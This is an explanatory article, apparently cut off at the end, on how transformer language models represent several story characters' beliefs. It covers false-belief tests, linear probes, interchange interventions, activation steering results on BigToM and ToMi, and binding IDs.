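# How language models represent several characters' beliefs and knowledge at once

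## What tracking several characters' beliefs requires

A large language model continues text by computing which word is likely to come next. Much of what people write is about other people, who rarely all know the same things. For example, a detective may suspect the wrong guest, or a child may not have noticed that the biscuits are gone. To continue such a passage sensibly, a model has to distinguish what each character knows, what each wrongly believes, and what is true in the story. Psychologists call this ability in humans theory of mind, and researchers use the same term for models. In this work, a character's "belief" is whatever a reader could justifiably attribute to that character from the text, whether or not it is true. Using the word this way does not imply that the model has a mind.

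*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a story that shows what this tracking requires. In a busy restaurant, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. Under the prompt's rules, a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching someone act, and the right answer is "unknown" where a character has no belief. So Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, and the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

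*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model that keeps Anna's belief separate from reality will complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with blue and "In fact the cup is" with red.

These examples are hard in different ways. Nobody in the restaurant story has a false belief, but Bob and Carla are each ignorant of one fact, so the model must track that Bob knows about the beer and Carla knows about the coffee. Anna does have a false belief, so the model must represent both the cup's actual colour and the colour she thinks it is. Hers is an asserted belief, meaning that the text states it outright. If the restaurant story also said that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he would believe that the cup contains coffee, although no sentence attributes that belief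 to him. This is a derived belief, because a reader has to infer it from what Bob saw.

### The false-belief test

Anna's cup is a simplified version of an experiment from child psychology that grew out of a debate about chimpanzees. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators pointed out that an animal could correctly predict what another will do without understanding that it has beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives an example in which one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. The first animal can predict that the second will go to the basket just from knowing that the chocolate is there. A correct prediction requires attributing a belief only when that belief differs from the facts.

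Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test in 1983. Children between three and nine watched a character put an object in one place and leave. The object was moved while the character was away, and the children had to point to where the character would look for it on returning. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two such sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When the middle group went wrong, they had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting wasn't the main obstacle. Children who passed could usually also reason from the character's belief, expecting that the character, when trying to deceive a rival, would send the rival to where the object actually was.

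The best-known version of the test dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it for children with autism. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for it.

Passing requires remembering both the chocolate's true location and its old one. A child who remembers only the true location says Sally will look in the box, and one who remembers only the old location can't say where the chocolate is now. The child also needs some way to pick the right location for each question. Keeping track of the physical facts comes before both of these abilities, and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) treats it as a likely prerequisite. Its stress tests include questions about where the object really is and who put it there, which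 a model can answer without considering anyone's beliefs.

Bloom and German argue that failing the false-belief test is weak evidence that a child can't reason about beliefs. Three-year-olds also fail when a photograph of the scene, rather than a belief, is out of date, so their trouble may have little to do with beliefs. Bloom and German thought success was far more informative, and that a chimpanzee's success would be big news. With language models, even success is open to doubt, because the training data may have included the test and its answers.

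That doubt fed a dispute in 2023 and 2024, which Keller and Eisenmann recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. He used forty new tasks, which a research assistant unaware of the hypothesis had written by hand to rule out memorised answers. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, and the older GPT-3.5 failed to register that the belief had changed. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to the models' failure to work out that people can see into a transparent bag, rather than to a missing theory of mind. Stating in the prompt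 that the person could see inside corrected many of the answers. By this point, each side could explain most of the other's findings. A model might answer correctly about Anna because it tracks her belief or because it has absorbed a great many similar stories. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that identical choices can come from different processes. To tell the processes apart, researchers had to look at what happens between the prompt and the answer.

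### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Short common words like "beer" are usually a single token. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, one of the models Prakash and colleagues analyzed, has 80 layers.

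A layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It adds something to it, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. For the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP term depends on that token's own vector, while the attention term brings in information from other tokens. Because each layer adds its output to the token's vector, information that an early layer added at "beer" can still be available to a much later layer.

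Attention is easiest to think of as fetching. Each layer has a number of attention heads working in parallel. In each head, the current token $t$ produces a query vector $q_t$, and every token $s$ that it can draw on offers a key $k_s$, which works like an address, and some content $v_s$. The head weights token $s$ in proportion to

$$\exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and brings back the weighted sum of the contents. Suppose the restaurant prompt ends with the question what Bob believes the bottle contains, followed by "Answer:". If the query at that final colon matches the key at "beer" and no other, the head brings back almost purely what sits at "beer". The address and the content are separate things, so the model could find the token by one property (it goes with Bob, say) and retrieve another (it is beer).

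The model can fetch information only from earlier tokens. When it processes "beer", it has not yet reached the question, so whatever it stores at that token has to serve any question that might follow. Once it reaches the question, it can fetch from the story's tokens but can't change what it stored there. Researchers can therefore check, token by token, what the model had worked out before it was asked about Bob.

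The simplest tool for that is a linear probe. Researchers take a few hundred stories like Anna's, with different believed colours, and record the residual stream $r$ at one chosen token and layer. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot r + b$ is positive when Anna believes the cup is blue and negative when she doesn't. If the probe also correctly sorts stories that weren't used to fit it, the information is present in a very accessible form. Probe results can easily mislead, though. If Anna's colour always came last in the training stories, a probe for "the last colour mentioned" would score just as well, and so would a model that merely repeated that colour. Steele and colleagues randomise the order of the two clauses to distinguish the believed colour from the last one mentioned.

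A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a model, but the model may not use it. Interchange interventions test whether it does. For example, a researcher runs the model on two versions of the restaurant story, each with a question about Bob. In the original, the correct answer is "beer". In the second version, David replaces Bob, so the correct answer is "unknown". The researcher then reruns the second version, but pastes in the activations that the name "Bob" produced in the original run. If those activations connect Bob to the bottle, the answer should change from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues run each such experiment on eighty pairs of stories and report the share in which the model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts.

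The most telling predictions are for an answer that neither run would give, because that result is hard to get by accident. For example, the question might be about Carla's cup, which holds coffee in the original story. In a second version, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. An experimenter can copy the activations at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. If the copied activations hold the drink itself, the model will answer "tea". If they hold something like "the drink that came first", the model will look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both versions.

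Pasting in a whole vector is crude, since the vector carries plenty besides the fact of interest. A finer version swaps only a subspace, a small set of directions in activation space. If $h_o$ is the vector from the original run, $h_c$ the one from the other run and $W$ the projection onto the chosen subspace, the model continues with

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W) h_o$$

so the part inside the subspace comes from the other run and everything else stays put. Take the run in which Anna believes the cup is blue, bring in the slice from a run with a red cup, and see whether the answer turns red. If it does, the slice carries the colour.

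Researchers find these subspaces by optimisation, searching for the directions that best change the answer. A strong enough search can find directions that change the answer when researchers intervene on them but that the model never uses otherwise. Steele and colleagues guard against this by comparing each effect with that of a random subspace. For some of their subspaces, they also delete the directions from an otherwise unmodified run to see whether the model still answers correctly.

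### Three senses of access

A character can "have access" to a fact in three senses. The fact is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations. It is used if it changes the model's output, which interventions establish. It is stated if the character claims to know it.

A probe can decode a distinction from a model's activations even when the subspace that controls the model's answer doesn't use it. Steele and colleagues found this at the colour words in Anna's story, where a probe can tell a believed colour from a true one, but the subspace that controls the answer there treats the two alike.

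Statements add a further complication once the model writes *as* a character. When the model is instructed to be Carla rather than to answer a question about her, it produces her words and choices itself, and Carla is then a persona, or simulated agent. The prompt may still contain the sentence about Bob and the beer. If the persona remarks on the beer, the fact has leaked into the words of someone who couldn't know it. A leak can also be silent. Carla might say that she has no idea what is in the bottle and then set out a beer glass for it, using the fact while denying that she knows it.

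The source of a fact also matters. The fact that Bob's bottle contains beer comes from the prompt, so a researcher can point to the tokens that introduced it and remove it by deleting the sentence. The fact that beer contains alcohol comes from training and is stored in the model's weights whatever the prompt contains. A persona may need to lack either kind of knowledge. For example, Carla shouldn't know about the bottle, and a physician in 1700 shouldn't know about antibiotics, but only the fact about the bottle can be removed by deleting a sentence. Ordinary belief tracking also relies on knowledge from training. In the transparent bag example, the text didn't say that a transparent bag would let the character see the popcorn.

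### Three designs with the same answers

At least three internal arrangements would get Bob, Carla and Anna right. They differ in what should happen when someone interferes with the activations.

The model could keep a separate store for each character and another for the facts. Anna's store would record the cup as blue, and the store of facts would record it as red. Steele and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which Melanie Sclar and colleagues built something like this by hand. It supports the model while it answers with explicit graphs of what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Sclar's group doubted that scale alone would give models the ability to track these beliefs. If models do develop such stores in training, changing one store should leave the others intact. Overwriting Anna's colour should change the answer about Anna but not the answer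 about the real cup, because the directions that carry her blue are separate from the ones that carry the true red. The arrangement is wasteful, since anything that Bob and Carla both witness has to be stored twice.

Or the model could keep every character's beliefs in one shared store and label each entry with its owner. The token "beer" would hold a label for Bob and the bottle, "coffee" would hold a label for Carla and the cup, and the model would answer a question about Carla by retrieving the entry with her label. Swapping the labels while leaving the drinks in place should then make the model answer that Bob's bottle contains coffee. The same directions should also encode a colour whoever it belongs to, so a subspace that researchers found by changing the colour Anna believes in should work about as well for changing the real colour.

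A third possibility is that the model doesn't represent any character's beliefs until it reaches a question about them. The vectors at earlier tokens would still be available, and the model would use them to work out who did what and who could see it. Before the question, a probe for Bob's belief about the cup should then find only what the words themselves reveal. Intervening on the story's tokens could change the answer by changing the record of what happened, but there would be no belief there to swap. In a similar result for stories about boxes whose contents change, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models keep no running account of all the boxes and instead encode the contents of the relevant one at the end.

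A model could also combine these arrangements, which is probably more natural than using any one alone. It could label each drink with the person who poured it while reading, then work out who was watching only when asked. It could store a stated belief like Anna's immediately and infer other beliefs later. Small and large models may also use different arrangements. A single experiment can therefore rule out less than it seems to. If the same directions encode both Anna's belief that the cup is blue and the fact that it is red, that is evidence against fully separate stores, but it doesn't show when the model works out what Bob saw.

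## What can be read from the model's activations about each character's belief

The simplest way to start choosing between these designs is to train probes on the model's activations and see whether any of them can detect a character's belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B, a small model tuned to follow instructions. Their stories came from BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 by filling in a template. In each story, a character wants something and acts on it, an event changes the situation, and the reader learns in the final sentence whether the character noticed.

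In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The researchers then add a bare statement about the milk and record the activations at its last token. They give each statement two labels, one for whether Noor would think it true and one for whether an all-knowing observer would.

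| Version | Statement | True for Noor | True for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

This design is better than it looks because the labels agree in only half of the cases, so a probe that had found only the truth about the milk would score 50% on Noor's belief. If the activations also represented whether Noor saw the swap, but as a separate fact, a linear probe could still get at most three of the four rows right. Her label depends on how the two facts combine, and a linear probe can only add up evidence. It can do better only if the model has already combined them.

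Zhu and colleagues fit two linear probes to every attention head, one for Noor's label and one for the observer's. Probes on many heads can predict the observer's label, and the best reach about 98% accuracy. For Noor's label, probes on most heads do no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceed 80% in the main experiment. That figure is slightly high, because the best head averaged 78.3% when they repeated the analysis with 100 different splits of the data.

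The best head scored 81% on true-belief stories and 76% on false-belief ones. That isn't far above the 75% overall that a linear probe could get from the two separate facts, which is also the baseline Zhu and colleagues test against. But such a probe would get all of one version of the stories right and only half of the other. The head's two scores are much closer together, so it probably carries some information about the combination of the two facts.

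The researchers also trained a four-way probe, which has to pick the correct row of the table. It computes a score for each row from the head's output $x$ and turns the four scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_m = \mathrm{softmax}(W_m x + b_m)$$

The best attention heads averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A single head can therefore encode both what Noor believes and whether she is right.

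The probes read activations at the end of the statement, so these results don't show whether the model worked out Noor's belief while reading the story or only once it had a claim to check. Finding out would require interventions on the story's tokens, like those Prakash and colleagues used to identify lookbacks, in which a later token uses a copied label to find an earlier one. Still, Noor's perspective is decodable even though the statement doesn't mention her and nobody has asked about her.

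### Steering the answer

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They gave it the stories, each with a two-option question about the character's belief. Without intervention, Mistral-7B got 95% of the true-belief versions right and 33% of the false-belief ones, so it mostly chose the option that matched reality.

The researchers then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their outputs in a chosen direction while the model wrote its answer:

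$$x_h \leftarrow x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction for head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is how much that head's activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and points towards "true for the character, false in fact".

| Push on Mistral-7B | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
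|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards the character's belief | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from the observer's belief | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Joint direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last column matters most because it scores getting both versions right, which requires an answer that depends on what Noor saw. A model that always names the real contents of the pitcher gets only the true-belief version right, and pushing it to always name the old contents would only switch which version it gets right. The joint direction raised the both-right score from 0.31 to 0.58.

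Shifting the model's activations along a probe's direction changed its answers, while shifting them along a random direction barely did, so the evidence goes beyond decoding. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, stayed almost unchanged (57.5% before and 57.7% after), so the shift wasn't simply making the model better at everything.

It is less clear what the push does. Pushing toward the character's belief alone didn't help at all, but pushing away from the observer's belief did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a strong signal for reality masks the signal for the character's belief. If so, much of the benefit may come from weakening reality's influence on the answer rather than from adding anything about Noor. That would fit Steele and colleagues' later finding that the separation between belief and reality lies in how the question selects a value.

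The result also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-7B, the joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of stories where the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, and a random direction raised it slightly more, to 0.40. This looks more like a bias towards false-belief answers than better tracking of beliefs.

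Some of the mistakes that steering corrected in Mistral weren't failures of belief tracking. In one story, a teacher called Cheng doesn't notice that a power cut has turned off his projector. The unsteered model chose the letter for "turned off", but correctly wrote next to it that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use.

The joint direction also helped on other tasks, though only slightly. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions, unchanged, to questions about what the character would do next. The share of questions the model answered correctly in both versions rose from 0.26 to 0.33. On questions that require inferring a belief from an action, it rose from 0.16 to 0.22. Random directions produced no gain on either task.

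Another test used ToMi, an older collection of stories written in a very different style. In a typical ToMi story, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the reader must infer that she didn't see the move. The direction from BigToM raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%.

### Larger models and reworded prompts

Zhu and colleagues tested only two models of similar size. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the work in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025) to twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the same kind of BigToM stories but probed the residual stream instead of individual attention heads.

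The character's belief was much easier to decode in larger models. Probes reached around 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B, but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large. The researchers attribute the gap to training, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning for chat, which is further training on instructions and sometimes on human ratings of the model's answers, helped small models most. It added up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but almost nothing for Llama-2-70B.

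Probes could generally read the observer's label from the first layers, but their accuracy on the character's belief started low and rose in the middle layers. This order makes sense if working out the character's belief requires combining what happened with what the character saw.

The observer's label may be too easy to predict, though. It could be read with 95% accuracy even from the activations of Pythia-70M, a model a thousand times smaller than the largest Llama-2. In these stories, a statement is true exactly when it describes the result of the event. A model could mark such statements by matching words, without keeping any general record of reality. This shortcut may partly explain why accuracy is higher for the observer than for the character.

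Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't alter what anyone in the story believes. They put ten random tokens before the statement, or added a second statement from an unrelated story. Accuracy on the character's belief generally fell, while accuracy on the observer's stayed high. They also specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, expecting this to remove an ambiguity because "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the beginning, but it didn't help.

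Stating the character's initial belief outright did help. When the story includes "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", the model only has to work out whether Noor later changed her mind, so the improvement is weaker evidence about beliefs that a model must derive from scratch.

To repair wrong answers, the researchers used a simpler kind of steering that needs no probes. They ran each story $p$ with a desired completion $c^+$ and an undesired one $c^-$, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer $\ell$:

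$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_\ell(p,c^+) - a_\ell(p,c^-)\right]$$

They then added a multiple of this vector at every token the model generated. With Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. The head-by-head method that Zhu and colleagues had used reached 59%. On the harder task of inferring beliefs from actions, adding the same vector raised the score from 31% to 87%.

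These gains are large, but some of them may have nothing to do with belief. The vector also raised scores on control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor makes a latte. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit does no harm, but it also suggests that the edit partly makes models better at choosing the correct option, whatever the question. Some models had a lot of room to improve at this. Llama-2-7B originally scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, which suggests that it was picking options by their position.

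### From short stories to dialogue

More recent work has tried to make models use this information in conversation. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on persuasion dialogues and on negotiations over food, water and firewood. The researchers ran two copies of a model. The first read the dialogue, and they copied its activations from one layer into the second, which had to answer a question about what a speaker believed, wanted or intended.

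Activations from the earliest layers worked best. For one negotiator's desires, Llama-3's accuracy was about 41% with activations from layer 2 and 2% with those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, which seems to contradict the middle-layer results.

These results may not conflict. Early activations are still close to the words of the dialogue, and the second copy can use its own layers to work out the answer. Given activations from layer 0, it is more or less processing the dialogue itself, and it does about as well as the ordinary model. Separate probes on Qwen2.5 also worked better on early layers, but a negotiator may well say outright that they need firewood, whereas Noor's false belief has to be inferred from what she missed.

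Li and colleagues then trained small add-on weights in the early layers until the second copy answered such questions better. When the adapted Llama-3 model wrote negotiation replies, human judges scored how well the replies reflected the speakers' mental states at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.165. This is useful for building a better negotiator, but it is weaker evidence of what ordinary models represent, because the training used the correct answers and changed the weights.

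### When a decodable state counts as a belief

As with any probe, these may detect information the model never uses, or something that merely accompanies the belief in the test sentences. The second problem has already affected probes for a model's own beliefs. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell whether a model took a statement to be true, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences, so they were not detecting truth.

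The BigToM stories have a similar weakness. Their false-belief versions say that the character did *not* see or notice the event. A model could follow the rule "if the last sentence contains a 'not', ignore the event" and arrive at Noor's belief without representing her. When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, their probes dropped to chance. This shows that the probes can't fit just any pattern, but it doesn't rule out a cue that accompanies the correct label in every story. The transfer to ToMi is better evidence, because Evelyn simply leaves the room and the rule doesn't apply. The gain there was about seven points, so the rule could still explain part of the BigToM result.

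Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal state as belief-like. Each comes in degrees:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings should be logically consistent and should survive rephrasing.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
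- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in the way one relies on a belief when deciding what to output.

They wrote these criteria for a model's own beliefs about the world. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied them to those beliefs and found strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and uniformity when the probes were trained on diverse data. The accuracy criterion has to change for Noor because her belief may be false. The reading should match the belief that the story gives us reason to attribute to her.

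By that standard, the character probes are only modestly accurate, at least in Mistral-7B, where even the best head gives wrong readings almost a quarter of the time. They are weakest on coherence, because adding ten random tokens makes Noor's belief harder to decode even though the tokens have no bearing on what she thinks is in the pitcher. A good test would also include "The pitcher does not contain oat milk", which should always get the opposite label from "The pitcher contains oat milk".

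The heads that did best on BigToM also tended to do best on ToMi, which is some evidence of uniformity across the two datasets. The correlation between the heads' accuracies was 0.86, but the directions within those heads were only moderately similar. Both datasets consist of short, simple stories, so this evidence covers a narrow range of subjects.

Steering provides the evidence that the model uses the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a demanding version of this test, in which editing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" should make it give worse advice about what to take out in the rain. The equivalent test for Noor is whether editing the model's representation of her belief changes its predictions of what she will do. The transfer to questions about actions is a small step towards that test. But steering alone can't show that the model normally uses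 the direction. Deleting the direction, as Steele and colleagues did with some of their subspaces, would be a stronger test.

### One character against an observer

The main limitation of the BigToM experiments is that they compare one character with an all-knowing observer, which better probes wouldn't fix. The coworker who swapped the milk also knows what is in the pitcher in both versions of the story. A probe for the observer's label would therefore work equally well as a probe for the coworker's belief, so the experiment can't show whether the model distinguishes the two. Similarly, the probe for Noor's belief may detect only how things would be without the event that somebody missed, and not who missed it.

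Separating these possibilities requires at least two characters with different false beliefs. Suppose Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, her manager thinks it contains soy milk, and it actually contains almond milk. The output of a probe for Noor's belief should change when her belief changes, but not when only the manager's does. *CoSToM* includes questions about both speakers in a dialogue but scores the answers about each one separately, so it doesn't test whether the model can change one speaker's belief without changing the other's.

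At least one model does mix characters up in its answers. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* includes questions to Olmo2-13B about a character who always knows where the object is. The other character's knowledge should not affect those answers, but it consistently did. The presence of verbs like "thinks", which leave open whether the belief is true, also consistently affected them.

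## How the model attaches facts to the right character

Binding means keeping each fact with the character it belongs to, and a model that mixes characters up has failed at it. In the restaurant story, the model has to represent more than Bob, Carla, beer and coffee, because the same four words would fit a story in which Carla poured the beer. Psychologists have studied the same problem in vision, where someone looking at a red square and a blue circle has to see which colour goes with which shape. Only the prompt pairs this Bob with this beer, so the model must hold the pairing somewhere in its activations.

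### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model puts matching internal labels, called binding IDs, on an entity and a fact about it. Most of their tests use a short text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. According to the hypothesis, "Alice" and "France" get one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model finds the country with Bob's label and names its capital. The labels don't depend on the content, so the first pair in any such text gets the same label.

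They first tested two predictions. One, factorizability, is that the model stores everything relevant about a fact at that fact's own token. If so, replacing the activations at "France" with those from the first country in another text should make the model place Alice in that country, without changing where it places Bob. LLaMA-30b behaved this way. When the researchers replaced the activations for both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and spread its guesses about Alice almost evenly.

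The other prediction is that binding does not depend on position. The models in this study apply position information inside each attention step, so an experimenter can change where a token's activations appear to be in the text. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. If the model used position to link facts to names, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving a country later in the text made it a slightly more likely answer for both people, so Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias.

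They then proposed a specific form for the labels. For the $k$-th pair, with owner $e$ and fact $a$, the activations are simple sums:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the content, such as "Bob" or "beer", while $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the owner's and the fact's versions of label $k$. If this is right, an experimenter can move a label without changing the content.

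The restaurant story shows how such a swap works. Bob and the beer carry label 1, and Carla and the coffee carry label 2. Let $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$ be the difference between the two labels on the drinks. Adding it at "beer" and subtracting it at "coffee" gives

$$f_A(\text{beer}) + b_A(1) + \Delta_A = f_A(\text{beer}) + b_A(2)$$

$$f_A(\text{coffee}) + b_A(2) - \Delta_A = f_A(\text{coffee}) + b_A(1)$$

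The beer now has Carla's label, so the model should answer a question about Bob with "coffee". Swapping the labels on the names instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested these four conditions on the capitals text, and the last column shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

| Labels swapped on | Bob | Beer | Carla | Coffee | Predicted drink for Bob | Original answers kept (capitals) |
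|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | beer | 99–100% |
| The facts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | coffee | 0–3% |
| The names | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | coffee | 0–1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | beer | 97–99% |

The recovery in the last row is the best evidence, because an edit that merely damaged the activations would also lower accuracy, but a second edit wouldn't then restore it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. To estimate $\Delta_A$, the researchers subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the differences over 500 samples to cancel out the effects of particular countries.

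The labels also work across different kinds of text. In texts with three pairs, researchers erased the labels and added back ones they had measured separately. Accuracy was 88% with labels from the capitals texts and 87% with labels from sentences that list both people first and both countries afterwards, so a binding ID does more than mark words as belonging to the same sentence. Labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 33% for guessing. The restaurant story requires a three-way binding of person, container and drink, and label swaps worked almost perfectly on a similar case with names, countries and hobbies. But the labels don't explain every kind of binding, because on a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned model attached each answer letter directly to its option.

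Models may learn these labels because the pairings in their training data keep changing. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to complete patterns such as A-B-A with arbitrary tokens. Swapping an abstract role inside the networks changed 98% of answers when any token could play any role in training, but almost none when each token always played the same role, which the networks could memorise. Diverse data also encouraged binding IDs in a separate task of matching owners to attributes, and even networks without attention showed signs of these IDs.

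### Labels that encode order

If the first pair always gets the same label, the label may just be the pair's position in the list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui tested this in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), using lists of seven boxes that began, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They recorded Llama2-7B's activations at the box's name in the question and looked for the directions along which those activations varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were mentioned, whatever their letters were. The researchers call this information the ordering ID.

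Moving along that direction gives a box someone else's contents. If $B$ projects activations onto the ordering subspace, the average shift from the first box to the $k$-th is

$$s_{1\to k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(B x_k^{(i)} - B x_1^{(i)}\right)$$

and the researchers add it, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations at the first box's name:

$$x_1^{*} = x_1 + \alpha B^{\top} s_{1\to k}$$

Dai and colleagues also tried steps of a fixed size. In one list, one step made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, two or three steps made it answer the map, and four made it answer the string, skipping the coat. Their explanation is that each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. The equivalent edit in the restaurant story would shift "Bob" in the question forward one step, and the model would answer coffee.

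Ordering IDs are different from token positions. Filler words at the start of the text shift every later token, but values along the ordering direction barely correlated with that shift. This fits the earlier position experiments if the model assigns labels in order as it reads and the labels then move with the activations.

The ordering remained almost as strong even when the text mentioned a coffee and a Box Z without saying that one was in the other. An ordering ID therefore gives the model a number that two things can share, but something else must determine whether the two are related. Dai and colleagues looked only at activations in the question, so their results don't show how the IDs get onto the story's tokens.

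The model seems to label each character by the order of the facts, not the order of the people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the activations after a question about Carol looked like those for a second fact in 96–99% of cases. Zhou then measured how activations at the end of the prompt change when a question switches from one fact to another, and added that change to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen answered with the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. Adding random directions almost never produced the intended fact.

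Stories usually attach more than one fact to a person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies this using texts that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the facts formed a grid, with the people's order of mention along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. When the researchers moved a fact's activations across this grid, the model favoured that fact most strongly in the cell for the person and relation in the question. A model could use such a grid to keep Bob's drink separate from his hometown while linking both to Bob.

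### What happens as the cast grows

Most of the early evidence came from texts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to twenty pairs, using nine models and ten tasks. One task, in which John and Mary fill cups and glasses at a busy restaurant, is nearly the same as the restaurant story.

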